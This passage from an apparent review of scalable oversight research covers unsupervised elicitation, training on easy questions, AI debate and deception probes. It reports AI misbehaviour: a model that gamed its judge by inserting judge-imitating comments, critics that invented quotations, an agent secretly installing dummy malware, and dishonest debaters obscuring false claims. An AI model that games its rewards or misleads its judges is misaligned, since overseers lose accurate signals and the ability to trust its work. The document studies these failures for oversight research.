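P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. The method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts *logical inconsistencies*, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

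1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do 3 and 4. The table calculates the score with α = 1. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each row uses the same probability for all four labels.

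| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The top row wins because a single idea, harmlessness, explains all four labels. The second row also follows one idea, but it reverses the usual meaning of "harmless", so the model finds it less likely. The third is free of contradictions but follows no single idea. The last row is the easiest to predict, and only the penalty for its two contradictory pairs rules it out. (The formula counts each pair in both directions, which makes four.)

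In the real experiments, α started at 50. With that weight and the same invented probabilities, the last row would score −14.3 and beat the top row's −21.1. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions as it goes:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far. The example may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
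3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, usually reject it. Large drops are less likely to survive than small ones, and the search becomes stricter as it continues.

The search needed about two to four steps per example. It recovered even when all the initial labels were wrong, though with a moderate loss of accuracy.

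### Results against true labels and crowd labels

The main experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The 8-billion-parameter version judged solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The 70-billion-parameter version judged pairs of chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each method judged correctly.

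| Task | CCS | ICM | True labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on true labels. On Alpaca, it scored 2.5 points higher than training on crowd labels, which came from one person per example. Correctness on Alpaca was measured against the majority vote of four people.

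A fourth task was to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while human annotators reached only 60%. This is one of the few experiments in which the model was much better than its human supervisors and the researchers could still check the answers.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They preferred poems that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. ICM can therefore elicit only concepts that the model already represents strongly.

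The largest trial used Claude 4 Sonnet. A faster version of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, using human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. A reward model based on the stronger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

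A direct test of the two reward models was less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 examples each, the model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. The human-label model reached 66% on two difficult sets of questions, while most of the other reward models tested were close to chance. But the unsupervised model beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. On this evidence, ICM can replace a small number of good human labels for a commercial model, but not yet a large number, at least on questions that people can judge.

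### How far simpler methods explain the results

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which components of ICM mattered. Fabien Roger worked on both this study and ICM. The team first put a few examples with *random* labels in the prompt, which alone gave a PGR of 0.53 to 0.93. On this scale, 0 is the untrained model's accuracy and 1 is the accuracy with a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so they must help by showing the model what kind of task it faces.

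The team then added *bootstrapping*, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples in the prompt for the next. They also removed contradictions after each round. For the mathematics problems, they marked the solution the model rated highest as true, along with any others that gave the same number, and marked the rest false. If the model rated every solution as more likely false than true, they marked them all false. The combination raised the PGR to between 0.83 and 1.00, and to between 0.91 and 0.99 when they fine-tuned the model on the labels. This method did not directly search for mutual predictability, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues considered the most important part of ICM, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

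Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments:

- *True labels leaked into the TruthfulQA task.* The consistency rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a national capital. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule allowed only "all true" or "all false". A model that recognized one as wrong would get all four right.
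- *The prompts ended with an unnecessary space.* Llama models usually expect a number after such a space, which may have lowered the accuracy of the untrained model and made the gains look larger.
- *The published code did not reproduce the results.* On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings were correct, and other teams reported similar trouble.

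The simple methods also succeeded only with small training sets. When the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained roughly another ten points of accuracy. The unsupervised methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach the model new things, which elicitation cannot do. They did not test ICM itself at that size.

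Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did get ICM to work on moral judgements with four open models. On a sample of everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. It did best on common-sense morality, where Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%. It did worst on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Mistral 7B's accuracy on those rose from 49% to 60%.

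These results support the claim that ICM finds what a model represents strongly. But the labels in this study record what people commonly think, so a method that recovered popular opinion would score as well as one that recovered moral truth. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly expect that their own methods could fail wherever a consistent and salient human belief is wrong.

### Training on easy questions

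A few reliable labels might exclude such beliefs, and easy questions are a natural source of them. Hase and colleagues tested in 2024 whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. They sorted questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and other measures of difficulty. They trained models on the easy questions in several ways, including fine-tuning and placing up to ten solved examples in the prompt. Training on easy questions usually recovered 70–100% of the improvement over the untrained model that training on hard questions produced.

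Easy labels can even be the better choice. In one test on science and mathematics questions, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the easy labels gave better results on hard questions than the hard labels did.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Llama 2 recovered 74% of the gain on college-level science and mathematics questions when the prompt contained solved examples from the eighth grade (age 13 to 14), and 57% when they came from the third grade (age 8 to 9). The second figure is still good for such a wide gap, but people had already answered all the college questions, and some may have been in the model's pretraining data. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to unsolved scientific questions.

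They suggest that easy examples prompt the model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which works the same way for easy and hard questions. If so, the choice of easy examples matters, because their labels can rule out a rival representation, such as "what experts think", only if experts are wrong about some of the examples.

### Three harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of these methods so far. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they argue that earlier datasets were unrealistically convenient because truth was the most salient feature, the examples were evenly divided between true and false, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lack one or another of these conveniences.

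The tests used Llama 3.1 base models, which had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning. The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which stood in for the much slower ICM. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements that one number is larger than another.

#### Salient features other than truth

The 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two, chosen at random:

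- When the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- When one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model.

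Two other datasets contained naturally occurring distractions. One consisted of statements by politicians and other public figures, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe did too. It was trained on number comparisons, so it had seen no examples that separate truth from politics. The other dataset consisted of news-site comments. Even when the prompt asked only about sexually explicit content, most methods detected toxicity at least as well. A clear question was therefore not enough to direct these methods to the right feature.

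#### Training sets with few or no bad examples

A developer who wants to detect malicious code will mostly have harmless code to learn from. To imitate this, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier experiment in which an AI agent either did its assigned task or secretly installed dummy malware. They used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

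They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two safe sequences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two malicious ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The safe sequence scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

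When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87. The mix of examples could not affect it because it learned only from number comparisons. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached there with a balanced training set. The 0.87 result is encouraging for easy-to-hard training, but it comes from one model and one task.

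In their shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that performance was poor even with balanced data, because of salient features such as length. On the mathematics problems, imbalance hurt CCS and PCA when every training example was correct, but they did as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

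#### Questions with no factual answer

For the last challenge, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and opinions scores in between.

They measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from the mathematics solutions. If solutions score +1 or −1 and every opinion scores 0, the share is 100%. If opinions also score +1 or −1, it is 50%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics alone. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the other unsupervised methods learned to tell mathematics from politics instead, which also lowers the share. A probe trained with true labels for the solutions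 and a target of 0.5 for the opinions did much better, so the model's activations do contain the information needed to separate the two.

### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from PCA, into an *ensemble*, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. In one version, each probe voted on the training examples, and the method reversed any probe that disagreed with the majority so far. In another, probes that did better on the labelled number comparisons had more influence.

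The other remedy was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels. The unsupervised CCS loss would pick out features that are salient in the hard examples, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably. PCA ensembles were the only methods to favour factual accuracy over political leaning in the public figures' statements, but they did not solve the similar problem with toxic comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried an earlier remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the activations into groups and subtracts each group's average, so that a distracting feature shared by a group cancels out. Cluster-norm made no appreciable difference when the prompt contained the professor's opinion.

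Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". This gave the probes an advantage they would lack in real use, where developers would not have those labels and such failures could go unnoticed. But the tests may understate what elicitation can do, because they left out methods that fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning produced many of the best results for ICM and bootstrapping. They also left out weak-to-strong training, so they do not show whether a weak teacher's labels would have steered the model away from the professor's opinion. A teacher who believed the professor would presumably make the problem worse.

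## Does debate help a weaker judge?

Debate is meant to make the supervisor's verdicts more accurate, whereas weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation leave the supervisor as weak as before. Developers train two copies of a strong model to win arguments in front of the supervisor, who acts as judge and may be a person or a smaller model. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, this training rewards honesty even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

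Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version as a game:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to win as often as possible.

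Developers need the debates only for training. In use, the model can give its answer and stop.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A liar has to defend every part of a false account, while the opponent can win by exposing one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that experiments have to test in each setting.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer defends the function by tracing its calculation step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which relies on a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation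 describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to check the version and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then each named a digit, one right and one wrong, and took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance, accuracy was only 74.4%. Neither debater could lie about the pixels themselves, but in most real arguments debaters can lie about the evidence.

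### What debate could achieve with perfect play

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory that a solution takes. A judge working alone can settle only questions that it can answer quickly. If a single adviser offers a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a hard sudoku. With two debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Quickly" and "reasonable" mean here that the requirement grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.)

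Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also say how many there are below 500. If it gives the true figure, 95, its claim implies 75 primes between 500 and 1,000, but there are only 73. The opponent points to that half, and the debater must split it again. After about ten steps, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to a trillion, the debate would take only about 40 steps.

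The debate is short because it follows only one line of argument, so the proof requires debaters who always choose the best line. It assumes that they have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in the class.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, the opponent could always tell which half contained the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can find the false one.

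Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A fast test shows that it is not, so both debaters know the claim is false. But the dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to say which range does contain one, which would mean factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The opponent can only guess, and will usually guess wrong. Similar arguments appeared in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

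One solution is to stop splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate that an honest debater can win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, they would need documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the splitting but gives the second debater an easier job:

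1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the error. If the estimate was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.
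5. The process repeats until a subclaim is simple enough for the human judge to decide.

Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has to pick one, and will probably pick a true one. The estimate for that subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little, and the estimator defeats the argument without finding the error.

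The disadvantage is that an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has up to a 10% chance of failing, so ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a certain drug, and two-thirds of them do, errors would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4, even if there are hundreds of studies. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence than to long proofs in which every step matters.

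An honest prover can win against any estimator if a stable argument exists and the prover knows whether the argument's subclaims are true. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. When no stable argument exists, the method tends to reject true claims, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

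The guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail on individual questions. In the proof, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that is about a billion, so each step must have few subclaims. The theorem also relies on the human judge's final verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this. How to apply the method to language models is still an open question.

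### Mixed results from 2022 to 2024

Many early experiments used questions about a long story. In the set-up that Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read the story, but the judge can see only the verified quotations they choose to show. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which they assign a single adviser one of two answers to argue for, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

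*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results when the debaters were language models that could see a text hidden from the judge. A study that Kenton led before the 2026 paper found a less consistent benefit when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from passing hidden evidence to the judge, which is easier than helping a judge evaluate a difficult argument.

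Early attempts to train debaters also had mixed results. The training in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in accuracy from training.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who hears only the wrong side half the time. High accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful model said would be very accurate but provide no oversight.

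They propose to measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth:

Score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here, p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the model argues for that one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge believes the model equally in both cases, the difference is zero. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions, debate did best by this measure, and consultancy did worse than a judge working alone. The trial used only one judge model and prompted the debaters without training them.

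### Training against a fixed judge

The most important test of debate is whether it still works when a model trains for a long time to win the judge's approval. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, and the stronger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

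The experiment compared three kinds of training:

- *Plain AI feedback.* The model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- *Debate.* A second copy of the model criticizes the solution, and the judge reads both. The model trains in both roles.
- *True rewards.* An automatic checker compares the final answer with the correct one.

Only the third kind used the correct answers for training. In the other two, the judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic, if there was one, received 0.25.

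With plain feedback, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

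With debate, the model did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. Its accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability may be more valuable than a higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer with debate. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When a judge starts to approve almost everything, the coefficient can fall sharply while accuracy falls only a little. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 65 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a coefficient of 0.49. A judge that approves all the correct ones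 and 28 of the 30 wrong ones still has an accuracy of 72%, but its coefficient is only 0.22. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with plain feedback and remained stable for much longer with debate.

#### How much of the gap debate recovered

Peak accuracy on the held-out problems was 74.74% with debate, 72.63% with plain feedback and 77.30% with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate the PGR with plain feedback as the floor and true rewards as the ceiling:

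PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Weak-to-strong experiments usually use the supervisor's own score as the floor. The second row of the table likewise uses the judge's score of 66.70%. The values in that row are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

| Floor | PGR of plain feedback | PGR of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback (72.63%) | 0 | 0.45 |
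| Judge's own accuracy (66.70%) | 0.56 | 0.76 |

In the second row, plain feedback from a weaker judge took the model more than halfway from the judge's level to the ceiling. Debate added another fifth of that distance.

These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier weak-to-strong scores, such as the 0.97 from Anthropic's agents. Those experiments trained the student on a fixed set of labels, usually with only two possible answers. The mathematics model wrote its own solutions and learned from the judge's reactions over many rounds, so it had time both to improve its reasoning and to find the judge's weaknesses. The ceilings differ in the same way, and the floors differ because the weak teachers had usually trained on true labels for the task, while this judge had no training in the experiment. Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to find each run's peak, which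 raises the score and would have done the same in the original weak-to-strong experiments.

The gap between plain feedback and true rewards is also narrow, so a change of one percentage point in debate's accuracy would move the 0.45 by about 0.21. The comparison uses four runs with debate, three with plain feedback and one with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

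#### Word limits and weaker judges

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

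The same paper also tested a weaker judge, whose hidden reasoning was turned off and whose reply was limited to fewer than 50 words. The model exploited this judge more quickly. Letting the solution's author reply to the critic brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. But the debates were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the author had misread the question, and the author responded with accusations and capital letters.

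In another test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without debate, and peak accuracy recovered to a similar level. This is a mild test, because an instruction in the prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

Debate was slower than plain feedback. Only half of each training batch improved the model's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Critics that did not train alongside the model did no better than plain feedback, so developers cannot avoid the slowdown by using an existing model as the critic.

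### When a critic is worth hearing

In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, but the result was less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections and exploitation of the judge got worse.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they had to limit how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. That may explain part of the difference, but Kenton and colleagues' early runs without word limits failed in a similar way. Both groups found that debate can improve solutions while teaching the critic to mislead the judge, but their results differ on whether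 a developer can keep this under control.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies what a critic needs to help a judge. It does not train any models. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with a form of consultancy in which the strong model defends its own solution without a critic. The tasks are programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

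The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the reasoning itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
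| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three cases and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two cases, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five cases, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

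The gains came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, with a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful cases. In training, approving a wrong solution is a more important error than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards bad reasoning. A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. However, a reply did help the weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues used, so rebuttals may matter more in training than in a single round of grading.

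Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis. The result for the first pair also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

A test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that getting the judge to use good criticism may be the harder condition to meet. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have revised its verdicts too rarely.

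### Human judges

People also resist arguments that contradict what they already believe, which Irving and colleagues listed as one reason debate might fail. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this resistance with two aids simpler than a full debate. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly by itself. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to accuracy overall, although it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

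Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On the specialist exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models overtake people on more subjects.

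The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as "mirror life" and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

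Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. These two comparisons cover only some of the 507 judgments. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 correct answers before and 53 after, but these counts are inferred.

The 16-point gain is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. But the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only moderately above it. The group with a single adviser started about ten points higher, so the gap of about nine points between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage. The comparison also has the weakness that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues identified, since the researchers made the adviser defend each statement in turn and it was therefore wrong half the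 time.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they describe this as a benefit that transferred. But the reported p-value was 1.0, so the result does not statistically support that conclusion.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Weighted voting, the most accurate group method for human judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

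Debate had mixed effects on model judges. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The models were much more accurate than the people to begin with, so they had less room to improve. No voting or discussion method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. These results matter for training because people could not read every debate, so developers would need AI judges for most of them.

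Discussion between judges could also favour wrong answers. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters, so their results do not show whether people would still judge accurately when facing a model trained to persuade them.

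### Larger gaps in ability

A judge also has to cope with increasingly capable debaters. Engels and colleagues examined this in 2025 with four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured gaps in ability with chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%. They also studied *nested oversight*, in which each system in a chain oversees a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues report that, at a fixed gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

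In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the gap between the judge and the stronger model was modest compared with the gaps debate is supposed to handle. The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems on its own, and the stronger model never exceeded 77.3%, even with true rewards. The judge and the debaters were also similar kinds of model. An extra reply partly compensated for a weaker judge, but nobody has shown that more rounds would do so for a judge that can solve almost none of the problems.

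## What can interpretability reveal about what a model knows?

Debate gives the judge more arguments, but the judge still sees only what the models write. Interpretability adds evidence from the activations behind an answer. Researchers build lie detectors to catch false reports and run audits to find hidden goals. In an audit, investigators search a model for a behaviour or goal that other researchers planted in it.

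In most of this work, a model counts as lying if it states something it believes is false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Researchers usually infer what the model believes from its answers when it has no reason to lie.

### Three ways to read activations

#### Supervised probes

A supervised probe learns from labelled examples, whereas contrast-consistent search uses none. A widely used deception probe comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built their version as follows:

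1. Take short factual statements and cut off the last five words of each. Run the model on each statement with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.
2. Record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens (words or parts of words) that remain.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the two sets. A linear classifier computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that it learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
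4. To test a new answer, average the probe's scores over all the tokens in that answer.
5. Flag the answer if the average is above a threshold, chosen so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.

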